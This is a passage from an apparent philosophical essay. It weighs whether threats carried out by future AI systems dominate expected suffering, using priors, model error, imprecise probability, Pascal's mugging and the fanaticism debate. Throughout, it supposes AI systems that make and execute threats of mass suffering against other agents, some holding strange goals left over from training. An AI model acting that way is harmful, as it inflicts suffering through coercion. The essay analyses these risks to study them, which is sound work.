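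The result depends heavily on the prior. In the comments on the second post, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that under a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions. Someone with this prior could never believe that one charity was a hundred times as good as another at the 90th percentile, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones.

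Shulman also derived a "Charity Doomsday Argument" from the normal prior. If humanity survives and settles the galaxy, past efforts to track dangerous asteroids had immense expected value. The prior rules out any project that effective, so humanity must go extinct early or remain small. He thought it absurd to draw this conclusion from intuitions about charities.

Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved is unreasonable, but defended a lognormal one and argued that his conclusion broadly holds even for a power law. That is true if the prior has a Pareto tail with an index above 1, because the adjusted value then eventually falls back to the prior's average as X grows. With an index of 1.5, however, the excess over that average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√X, compared with 1/X under the normal prior. If the index is below 1 and the distribution has no ceiling, the adjusted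 value keeps rising. At an index of 0.5, which is close to the estimates for war deaths, it grows in proportion to √X. A proponent who thinks severity has such a fat tail can therefore accept Karnofsky's method and still expect larger threats to matter more.

The result also depends on how the error grows with the estimate. If the error stayed fixed, every estimate would shrink by the same percentage, so larger estimates would always remain larger after the adjustment. Toby Ord, a philosopher who also commented, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope figures, the chance that the true value is zero or less should stay the same however large the estimate is, which requires the error to grow in proportion.

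Shrinkage can still be severe when the prior is fairly wide. Suppose someone estimates that an executed threat causes 10,000 times the total suffering expected from all other sources, and thinks this could easily be wrong by two orders of magnitude in either direction. Their prior is lognormal, centred on a ratio of 1, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The adjusted ratio has a median of about 6 and a mean of about 53, compared with a mean of 14 under the prior alone. If agents are expected to make 0.1 serious threats, the adjustment raises the break-even execution rate from 0.1 per cent to 19 per cent. Raising the original estimate 100,000-fold would raise the adjusted mean only tenfold.

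### When the argument for a tiny probability is wrong

Sceptics also use extreme figures. An argument that capable agents would execute fewer than one threat in a billion needs the same scrutiny as an argument that the threats would be a billion times worse than anything else.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

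P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 per cent instead, the total is about one in 100,000. In both cases almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

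A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. An argument can also fail because its background theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important.

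*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking in Oxford put the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument behind that figure had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the overall risk would be about 10⁻¹², 28 orders of magnitude higher than the physicist's bound.

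Uncertainty about the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate will usually raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher, though it could in principle lower it. An estimate very close to 1 will usually fall once possible errors are taken into account.

For executed threats, the possibility of error weakens the sceptic's bound on the execution rate. In the simple game earlier, expected harm stays below d, the target's loss from conceding, however large the threatened harm S is. Suppose that d is 10, and that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the game is a bad model of real threats, in which case agents execute 1 per cent of them whatever their size. This adds one in 100,000 to the execution rate:

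| Threatened harm (S) | Expected harm if the model is right | Expected harm added by model error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | below 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | below 10 | 10 |
| 1 billion | below 10 | 10,000 |

At a billion units, nearly all the expected harm comes from a possibility with only a 0.1 per cent probability. This may be proponents' best argument, because it holds even if the sceptic is almost certainly right about how agents bargain.

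The argument depends on the 1 per cent figure staying the same for threats of every size. A sceptic can reply that agents have reasons outside the game to avoid executing enormous threats, such as the resources they would use up. If the execution rate in the flawed case also falls in inverse proportion to S, expected harm stops growing. But the sceptic now relies on two arguments that could be wrong, which raises the question of how likely it is that both are.

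Additional arguments help. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But the arguments for a low execution rate aren't fully independent. The claims that AI systems will find a bargain, avoid wasting resources and respond sensibly to credible threats all depend on those systems pursuing their goals competently. An AI system with a strange commitment left over from training could make all three claims fail at once.

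Model error also affects the proponent's figures. Suppose a simple calculation gives an execution rate of one in a billion and a severity of 10 billion times the expected suffering from other sources. Their product is 10. If allowing for errors raises the rate to one in 10,000 and lowers the severity to 1,000 times, the product is 0.1. Both corrections make an extreme figure more ordinary, and together they make executed threats look a hundred times less important. Corrections of different sizes could have made them look more important.

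### When evidence supports only a range

People who find these corrections arbitrary can use *imprecise probability*, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions that the evidence allows, rather than a single one. For example, someone might think the execution rate for large threats could reasonably be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in a hundred. If the break-even rate is one in a thousand, threats dominate expected suffering under some of these distributions but not others, so the evidence neither establishes nor refutes dominance.

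The midpoint of the range depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is about 0.5 per cent, five times the break-even rate, while their geometric mean is one in 100,000, a hundredth of that rate. Because the two averages fall on opposite sides of the break-even rate, choosing one without a reason makes the conclusion arbitrary.

A defender of precise probabilities would say that the arithmetic mean is the right average if each possible execution rate is weighted correctly, because expected suffering is proportional to the mean rate. High rates affect the mean most. A weight of more than 10 per cent on a rate of one in a hundred pushes the mean above one in a thousand, even if all the other rates are near zero. This favours the proponent, who needs only a modest chance that agents execute threats fairly often. But the proponent still needs a reason to put that chance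 at 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and someone who holds imprecise probabilities thinks the evidence doesn't provide one.

If the break-even rate is above 100 per cent, the question is settled even when the range of estimates is wide, because no execution rate can be that high. Better evidence about incidental suffering could therefore settle it, even with little new evidence about bargaining. However, the total for other sources includes suffering from causes nobody has thought of, so the break-even rate is imprecise too.

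### Cluelessness about what would help

Even if threats clearly dominated expected suffering, it might be unclear whether a particular project would reduce them. DiGiovanni discusses this problem, *cluelessness*, in his guide to s-risks, citing the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The probability of an s-risk may depend on factors that people today will never understand well, and unpredictable events could cancel or reverse the effects of what they do now. To limit the problem, he suggests influencing which long-lasting state the world enters in the near future, since that requires predicting only the path to that state, or putting later generations in a better position to act on what they learn. Both still require knowing which states or conditions make s-risks less likely.

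His later work is more pessimistic. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises an argument from his series of essays on *unawareness*, which means that many consequences of an action have not occurred to us at all or have occurred to us only in vague outline. The argument has three premises:

1. Preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds requires some reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
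2. If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason, and the two actions are incomparable.
3. People do understand the consequences of their actions across the whole cosmos that coarsely.

He concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. People could still act on honesty, compassion and other values with a narrower scope, so not every choice would be arbitrary.

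Suppose the evidence allows any figure from 0 to 0.03 per cent for the chance that work on commitment technology prevents a catastrophic threat from being carried out, and the same range for the chance that it causes one to be carried out. The work is beneficial under some pairs of figures and harmful under others. On DiGiovanni's view, an action is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable set of estimates, so this work is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

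Some critics reply that the unknown consequences should cancel out, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing this is different from knowing that good and bad consequences balance exactly. Discovering a new way a project could backfire should also change what people expect about effects they haven't discovered, so they can no longer assume that those effects cancel out.

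Others say that intuitive judgements only have to be slightly better than chance, and that people already make everyday choices under similar ignorance. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday choices involve unawareness, but thinks there is less of it, because people understand the mechanisms better and have seen similar choices work before. He worries that intuitions about the far future might reflect biases in which possibilities people think of, and so could be worse than chance.

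Another objection is the money pump, in which a person who finds many options incomparable can accept a series of trades that leaves them with something they consider worse than what they started with. DiGiovanni replies that this objection relies on a controversial principle about sequences of choices, which he finds far less plausible than his first premise. But he says he feels relatively confused about that premise, and about whether people should go with a best guess when they can't justify a precise figure. He expects criticism of those two points to be the most productive.

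It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that anyone who thinks threats dominate expected suffering needs separate evidence that their project makes those threats less likely to be carried out. The size of the threatened harm is not evidence of that.

### Wagers that point in opposite directions

When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, people sometimes act as if one of them were true because their actions would matter most if it were. This is a wager, as in Pascal's original argument for believing in God. The argument from scale encourages a wager on worlds in which agents do execute large threats. Many other wagers are available to someone who wants to reduce future suffering:

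| Act as if... | Work that this favours |
|---|---|
| Powerful actors will be in serious conflict and rarely compromise | Preventing threats |
| Future societies will bargain well and respect minority concerns | Spreading concern for suffering, so that it counts in the bargain |
| Surrogate goals will fail, or nobody will use them properly | Finding out why, and looking for other defences |
| Surrogate goals will remove all the harm wherever AI systems use them | Threats against humans, or incidental suffering |
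| Very simple animals and small digital minds can suffer | Incidental suffering on a huge scale |
| Some source that nobody has identified is very large | Broad improvements that help against many sources |

The first two wagers contradict each other, and so do the two about surrogate goals. Each can look compelling on its own because it describes a world where the recommended work would do a lot of good.

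We can compare work on threats with spreading concern for suffering by weighting the benefit of each by the probability of the world where it helps. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a world full of conflict, where work on threats would prevent 100 units of suffering, and a 90 per cent chance of a world that bargains well, where spreading concern would prevent 20. If each kind of work is useless in the other world, work on threats prevents an expected 10 units and spreading concern prevents 18. Spreading concern therefore prevents more expected suffering, even though work on threats would prevent five times as much in the world where it helps.

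Deciding to act on a possibility because its stakes are high does not make it more likely. Someone who gives conflict a 10 per cent chance, and works on threats because of the stakes, should keep that estimate. If years of imagining conflict lead them to treat it as 90 per cent likely, their next calculation will make the expected harm nine times as large, and they will have counted the stakes twice. Baumann warns of a similar bias in thinking about the future, in which people implicitly give an assumption they find plausible a probability close to 1.

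### Small but not Pascalian

Proponents can reply that this does not make executed threats comparable to a magician in an alley. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticises how people have started to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. Many sensible precautions fit that description. Ord and colleagues put the annual probability of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, and governments still pay to assess the risk. According to Shulman, tracking 90 per cent of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs cost a few million dollars a year for about two decades.

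The asteroid figure is small but well supported, which suggests that the size of a probability matters less than what it is based on. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* illustrates this with two cases. In the first, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the second, a warlord asks for the same change and in return will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Both payoffs are extremely unlikely, but snow in Los Angeles fits our best understanding of the world, while successful magic would force us to abandon it.

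Executed threats are closer to the snow example in some respects. Ordinary game theory includes bargaining failures, and nothing in known physics prevents an AI system from controlling many star systems. Philosophers seriously dispute whether digital minds can suffer, so that possibility isn't outlandish either. The combination is the least certain part, because agents must acquire these resources, make a threat involving suffering, meet a refusal and then carry out the threat. With 0.1 expected threats and an execution rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of executions is one in 10,000, far more than Bostrom's 1 in 10 quadrillion. If the rate for the largest threats is one in a trillion, the expected number is one in 10 trillion. The proponent's reply therefore assumes an execution rate that the sceptic disputes.

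*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a similar reply for AI disasters in general. It compares them with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned of danger without large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The essay rejects the mugging objection, arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be right about AI disaster, but most such disasters don't involve one AI system executing a threat against another, so those probabilities can't be used as estimates of the execution rate.

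Numerical estimates for executed threats are hard to find. Forethought's 2025 figure of 1 per cent of all resources going to executed threats is an assumption in a worked example, not a forecast. In a 2026 essay, DiGiovanni argues against putting precise values on questions this far beyond our understanding. In an earlier guide, he says only that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He bases this comparison on general considerations about incentives and the lack of direct evidence, not on a model or a survey.

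Even a reliable probability for s-risks as a whole would not show how much of that risk comes from executed threats. If experts agreed on 1 per cent, executed threats might account for nearly all of it or for a thousandth of it. To test whether executed threats dominate expected suffering, forecasters would have to estimate separately how many large threats AI systems will make, how often targets will refuse them, and how often the threateners will then carry them out.

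## The objection that tiny probabilities should not decide

Suppose forecasters agreed that an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of executing a threat that would cause a million units of suffering. The expected suffering would be 100 units, but many people would still not call this worse than 99 units that are certain to happen. They would resist even more if the chance were one in a trillion and the harm 100 million times greater, though the expected suffering would be the same. They accept the estimates but think that some chances are too small to decide anything, however bad the outcome.

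People who raise this objection reject fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a negative version, about harms: for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite loss y such that it is better to lose x for certain than to face y with probability p. The positive version makes the matching claim about goods. Russell thinks it natural, though not inevitable, that the two go together.

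The objector denies premise 4, that people should weigh outcomes by expected units. Rejecting fanaticism doesn't change the calculation behind the majority claim. If threats account for 300 of 301 expected units, they do so on any view about risk.

The objector can also accept many precautions that will probably prove unnecessary. In Russell's example, Kayla has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday party in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. The cough is very likely an allergy, but staying at home is still reasonable. The dispute is about how far this reasoning extends.

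### From a certain harm to a remote disaster

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to stop accepting slightly lower probabilities for much larger payoffs. In its story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 swaps, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

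The same chain works for harms if a disaster ten times as bad, at 90 per cent of the probability, is always worse. A 90 per cent chance of 10 units of suffering is then worse than one unit for certain, an 81 per cent chance of 100 units is worse than that, and so on. After 132 steps, the chance is below one in a million and the disaster is 10¹³² units. If "worse than" is transitive, this remote chance of disaster is worse than the certain unit.

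Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky prospects has one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory implies the conclusion at the end of the chain, which is roughly fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, the chain breaks at some point where no increase in the harm, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. On a *non-transitive* theory, every step holds, but the last prospect is not worse than the first.

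The argument against timidity is strong, even though timidity may sound like the moderate choice. Put in terms of harms, it starts with a 10 per cent chance that 1,000 people suffer. Suppose we change the bad case so that, if it occurs, there is a 99 per cent chance that 10,000 people suffer and a 1 per cent chance that 999 do. This is surely worse. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, nobody suffers in the 1 per cent case, and the overall chance of an immense disaster is 9.9 per cent. Each change made things worse, so the result should be worse than the original 10 per cent chance. A timid theory has to deny this conclusion in some cases of the same form.

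Chains of this length need disasters of unlimited size. In the real world there may be a ceiling, and it limits how far the argument can go. Russell quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster could contain 10²³ biological humans. If digital minds and more distant galaxies raise the largest possible disaster to 10³⁰ times the smallest one under consideration, there is room for thirty tenfold steps:

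| Tenfold steps | Harm compared with the start | Chance left if each step keeps 90% | Chance left if each step keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 billion times | 35% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ times | 12% | 1 in a million |
| 30 | 10³⁰ times | 4% | 1 in a billion |

Accepting only the 90 per cent steps never takes the probability below 4 per cent, which few people would call tiny. But anyone who thinks a disaster ten times as bad is worse even at half the probability is committed to taking one-in-a-billion chances seriously, if the disaster is large enough.

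### How much of this the argument from scale needs

Full fanaticism covers every probability above zero. The argument from scale needs only the probability that executed threats actually have. In an earlier example, that was about 1 in 10,000. An expected-value maximiser treats a 1 in 10,000 chance as worse than one certain unit once the disaster exceeds 10,000 units. People who accept only a weaker trade-off need a larger disaster:

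| Chance kept at each tenfold step | Steps needed to reach 1 in 10,000 | Size of disaster needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88 | 10⁸⁸ units |
| 50% | 14 | 10¹⁴ units |
| 20% | 6 | 1 million units |
| 12.5% | 5 | 100,000 units |

So the proponent does not need fanaticism, but some modest principles are too weak to support the argument. If incidental suffering takes up 0.01 per cent of all resources at an intensity of 1, an executed threat that used every resource would need an intensity of 10 billion to be 10¹⁴ times as bad. A person who accepts only the halving steps therefore has little reason to agree that threats outweigh incidental suffering at these odds. To agree, they would have to accept trade-offs much closer to those of expected value.

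That comparison assumes that the incidental suffering is certain. If it has only a 1 per cent chance of occurring, an executed threat is 100 times less likely than the incidental suffering, rather than 10,000 times, and seven halving steps cover the difference. The threat still has to be 10 million times as bad as the incidental suffering. If the chance of an execution is only one in 10 trillion, it takes 44 halving steps to get there from certainty, but the assumed ceiling allows only 30.

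Full fanaticism could draw attention away from AI threats. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given very weak further assumptions, anyone who is reckless about finite payoffs must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff. The same reasoning applies to harms. A consistent fanatic would therefore neglect a 1 in 10,000 chance of a galaxy full of suffering to reduce a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of suffering that never ends. AI threats may not be the most likely source of such endless suffering.

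According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's work on anti-fanaticism, efforts to reduce existential risk are also better modelled as small shifts in middling probabilities than as bets that either do enormous good or achieve nothing. For example, a treaty might reduce the chance of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent. The chance of conflict is not tiny, but the chance that the treaty prevents it is only 1 in 10,000. Someone who refuses to act on small chances has to decide whether they mean the chance of the disaster or the chance that their action prevents it.

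### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse, without assuming that people should maximise expected value. The examples below are adapted from the paper, with harms in place of goods.

He gives little weight to the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings discredit carelessly rounding 1 per cent to zero, but it is less clear that they discredit a considered refusal to act on a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

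Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and thinks that no disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance is worse than losing 1,000 units for certain. They might still agree that a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10¹⁵ units is worse than losing 10 for certain. But if we multiply both losses by 100, to 10¹⁷ and 1,000, they no longer think the unlikely loss is worse. Wilkinson finds this very hard to accept. If every unit is by definition equally bad, multiplying all the losses by the same number shouldn't change which prospect is worse.

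Defenders of the objection could avoid the reversal by holding that a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, however severe, is never worse than a certain loss, even a pinprick. But if we raise the probability from one in a billion to certainty in very small steps, there must be a step at which no disaster at the lower probability is worse than a pinprick at the higher one. Otherwise the chain from the previous section would apply again. Since the steps can be as small as we like, an undetectable difference in probability would matter more than any difference in suffering.

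AI systems can't change how much people suffered in ancient Egypt, so it seems that this suffering shouldn't affect which of two future risks is worse. Under the principle Wilkinson calls *Background Independence*, adding the same fixed outcome to both options never changes their ranking. Anyone who denies this principle may need to find out how much people suffered in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to prevent a threat.

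People who accept the principle still face a problem, because they are uncertain about the past. Here Wilkinson uses *stochastic dominance*. One prospect is worse than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of suffering, and more likely to reach at least one level. This principle is much weaker than expected value, and even most critics of expected value accept it.

Neither a certain loss of 10 units nor a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous disaster dominates the other, since the first is more likely to cause a loss of at least 10 units and the second is more likely to cause a loss of at least a million. We can then add uncertainty about the net suffering in ancient Egypt to the comparison. Suppose this suffering follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very fat tails on both sides, with half the probability within 10 million units of the middle.

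The certain loss brings the total up to the level at the middle of the curve only if the past falls short of that level by less than 10 units, which has a chance of about 3 in 10 million. The disaster does so if it happens and the past falls short by any amount it can make up, which has a chance of about 5 in 10 million. If the disaster is large enough, it is also more likely than the certain loss to bring the total up to every other level. It therefore dominates the certain loss, so it is worse, even for someone who would have said otherwise if they had known exactly what happened in Egypt.

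Wilkinson's last argument shifts the uncertainty to how much people suffered in the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Suppose someone could find out exactly by spending years on research. Background Independence implies that, whatever they learned, they would then judge the disaster no worse than the certain loss. Yet before doing the research they must judge it worse, even though they know the research would change their judgment. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

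### Russell's replies

Russell accepts that these results are strange, but argues that the principles behind them count against fanaticism as well.

His first target is an argument from Beckstead and Thomas that resembles the Egyptian one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that 1,000 people will suffer in a distant galaxy, whatever we do. One action would make 10¹⁵ people suffer here if and only if those distant people suffer. Another would create a chance, a trillion times smaller than 1 per cent, that 1,000 people suffer here when the distant people do not. The first action is obviously worse. But if we count both galaxies, the first action gives a 1 per cent chance of slightly more than 10¹⁵ victims, while the second gives a very slightly higher chance of 1,000 victims. Timid theories can rank the second action as at least as bad, so their verdict depends on a galaxy that nobody can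 affect.

The general principle behind this argument is *Separability*: adding the same far-away prospect to both options, even an uncertain one, never changes their ranking. Russell uses a set of lotteries to show that it conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of lives matters. His lotteries create happy lives, but they can also be lotteries for victims. Flip a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W produces 2 victims if this happens on the first flip, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but one victim fewer in each case, so each is less bad than W. An extra coin links them:

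| Result | Extra coin heads: 1st flip | 2nd | 3rd | Extra coin tails: 1st flip | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

By Separability, W here and a second W in a distant galaxy should be worse than X here and Y there. But the bottom row is twice the top one, so the two combinations always produce the same number of victims. One of the principles must therefore be rejected, and Russell would keep stochastic dominance. Beckstead and Thomas could restrict Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes, which is consistent and still supports their argument. But Russell suspects that any reason to believe the restricted version is also a reason to believe the general one.

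Russell replies similarly to the Indus Valley argument. Wilkinson relies on the principle that if one option wouldn't be worse than another no matter what you learned, it isn't worse now. Russell calls this *Negative Reflection* and shows that, given stochastic dominance, it rules out fanaticism.

Fanaticism allows gambles that are worse than every one of their possible results. Take two independent gambles of this kind, X and Y, where each result of Y is slightly worse than the corresponding result of X. Y is then the worse gamble. But once we learn Y's result, we are comparing a single finite loss with the whole of gamble X, and X is worse. Fanatics must therefore judge Y worse now while knowing that they will judge X worse after learning Y's result, whatever it is, which is the position that Wilkinson found absurd.

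The arguments for and against fanaticism both use lotteries with no largest outcome. If physics limits how much suffering is possible, neither Russell's lotteries nor Wilkinson's Cauchy distribution can exist, and strict fanaticism cannot be true because it requires outcomes of unlimited size.

Russell also finds that avoiding fanaticism about happy lives by giving them diminishing value can lead to fanaticism about miserable ones. Suppose an outcome with n happy lives has a value of −2⁻ⁿ. No happy lives is worth −1, one is worth −0.5, and no number of them can bring the total above 0. This satisfies Background Independence. To satisfy it for miserable lives too, the same curve has to continue downwards, so that one miserable life is worth −2, ten are worth −1,024 and thirty are worth about −1.07 billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of thirty miserable lives is then worse than one miserable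 life for certain.

This formula is only an illustration, but Russell proves a general version, in which Background Independence and several other plausible principles together imply at least one of the two forms of fanaticism. People who avoid the positive form by capping the value of happiness may end up with the negative form, which is the one that matters for the argument about threats.

Russell doesn't know which principle to give up and thinks it is too early to be confident. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that the premises of an Egyptian argument can be defended against objections from Russell and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell. Tarsney (2025), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that anti-fanatical intuitions, taken in full generality, conflict with three very plausible principles: that betterness is never circular, a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome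 could be made better or worse. Someone who believes in a physical ceiling might question the third. The argument that everyone must be a fanatic needs more contentious premises, so Tarsney does not draw that conclusion. He favours a permissive view, on which a person may take the long shot or decline it.

Others would accept a less simple theory to avoid this. Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, compares moral theorising to fitting a curve to data. Simplicity matters only up to a point, so a theory can include exceptions for extreme cases. Such an exception would protect people from Pascal's mugger. It is less useful for executed threats, because the two sides disagree about whether these threats are an extreme case.

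### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to stop tiny probabilities from deciding is to treat those below some cut-off as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have recently defended versions of it. Whether it rules out executed threats depends on the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000 as an illustration, while *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a 2025 blog post by Bentham's Bulldog, uses 1 in a trillion. An executed threat with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would count under both cut-offs. At 1 in 10 million it would count only under the second, and at 1 in 10 trillion it would count under neither.

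Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with probability zero must also let them ignore outcomes with probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore any probability below some number, the same reasoning lets them ignore any probability below twice that number, then three times, and eventually all probabilities. He adds that the version Smith seems to prefer lets the cut-off vary from case to case and so doesn't exclude fanaticism.

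The usual defence of expected value is that it works well over a long series of gambles. Monton objects that a human life is too short for one-in-a-billion gambles to succeed, and questions why anyone should take them. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns the whole world, where so many people make decisions that even very unlikely gambles eventually succeed. This answer is weaker for threats between AI systems than for medicine or road safety. The bets of a thousand people who work on the same future conflict are not independent, because they all lose if the conflict never comes.

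The hardest problem for a cut-off is what to apply it to. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of executing a catastrophic threat:

| Event | Probability | Cut-off of 1 in 100,000 | Cut-off of 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular system executes a threat | 1 in a million | Ignore | Count |
| At least one system does | About 1 in 1,000 | Count | Count |
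| A career that cuts the total risk by a thousandth prevents an execution | 1 in a million | Ignore | Count |
| A donation that cuts it by one part in 10 billion prevents an execution | 1 in 10 trillion | Ignore | Ignore |

If the developer of each system uses the stricter cut-off, all 1,000 developers ignore the risk from their own system, even though the combined risk is above that cut-off. The problem gets worse when outcomes are described in more detail. Every complete account of how a threat might be carried out, down to which star and which minute, has a probability below any reasonable cut-off, and so does every equally detailed account of a future in which nothing goes wrong.

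Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends, except to break ties. This *tail discounting* might, for example, ignore the worst outcomes up to a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. If executed threats have a total probability of 1 in 1,000 and are worse than anything else, it would then ignore the worst 1 per cent of them and count the rest. That could still remove most of the expected harm. In the earlier example, where the ceiling was a million times the minimum, the worst 1 per cent accounted for 91 per cent of the expected harm.

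The repair also settles the question of individual effort in the proponent's favour. Tail discounting compares whole futures, so a career that lowers the risk of a threat being carried out from 0.1 per cent to 0.0999 per cent improves a part of the distribution that counts, even though the career has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing anything. Petra Kosonen reaches a related conclusion about the long-term future in general. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she thinks discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but does not remove the case for caring about the far future.

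But any sharp cut-off gives bizarre results for probabilities near it. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, torment across a galaxy with a probability just below that counts as no worse than a pinprick with a probability just above it. A cut-off also leaves some long shots in place, since a 1.1 in 100,000 chance still outweighs any certain outcome if the stakes are large enough. Someone who dislikes betting on chances just below the cut-off is unlikely to be comfortable betting on chances just above it.

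People who use a cut-off can also lose money for nothing. Suppose a company ignores any chance of disaster below one in a million. If a coin lands heads, it will face a 1.5 in a million chance, and if tails, none. After the toss, it can buy complete protection for 10 units. Before the toss, the chance of disaster is only 0.75 in a million, so the company ignores it and sees the 5 units it expects to spend on average as a waste. It therefore pays 1 unit to cancel its right to buy. If the coin lands heads, the risk is above the cut-off, so the company pays 1 unit to restore that right and 10 for the protection, spending 12 in total instead of 10. If the coin lands tails, it has lost 1 unit. A company that foresaw all this could refuse to cancel, but it would then be keeping a plan to spend money on a risk that its own rule tells it to ignore.

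### A limit on how bad things can get

The other escape is to keep the probabilities and put a floor under disvalue, so that beyond some point further victims make an outcome hardly any worse. One simple formula for the badness of x units of suffering is

badness = x / (x + 1,000,000)

Badness rises almost in proportion to the amount of suffering at first, reaches one half at a million units and never exceeds 1. A billion units have a badness of 0.999, and a trillion have a badness of 0.999999. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an executed threat therefore has an expected badness below 0.0001, however many galaxies the threat would fill with suffering. Slightly more than 100 units of certain suffering would be worse.

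This defeats the argument from scale, but it leads to extreme risk-seeking. Anyone who uses the formula would choose a 99.9 per cent chance of a trillion units of suffering over a certain billion, accepting almost a thousand times as much expected suffering for a small chance of escaping it altogether. Beckstead and Thomas consider this even more implausible than the extreme caution that follows from a ceiling on happiness. They also doubt the idea behind the formula, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

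The formula also makes threats matter less in a universe that is already terrible. If there are no other victims, an executed threat of a billion units adds 0.999 to the total. If incidental suffering already comes to a billion units, the same threat adds about 0.0005, which is 2,000 times less. So someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that the universe is full of suffering, and thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it is nearly free of suffering, should choose mostly on the basis of the unlikely case. The limit was meant to stop such small probabilities from deciding. Beckstead and Thomas give a parallel example about happiness, in which historians in a utopia can't quite rule out that the past was as miserable as ours.

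Whether a floor weakens the argument from scale depends on where the floor is. If badness reaches half its maximum at 10⁴⁰ units instead of a million, the badness of disasters of up to 10³⁰ units is still almost exactly proportional to their size, and the argument is unaffected. To weaken the argument, the floor has to make a galaxy of suffering barely worse than a planet of it, and a floor is least believable when it implies that.

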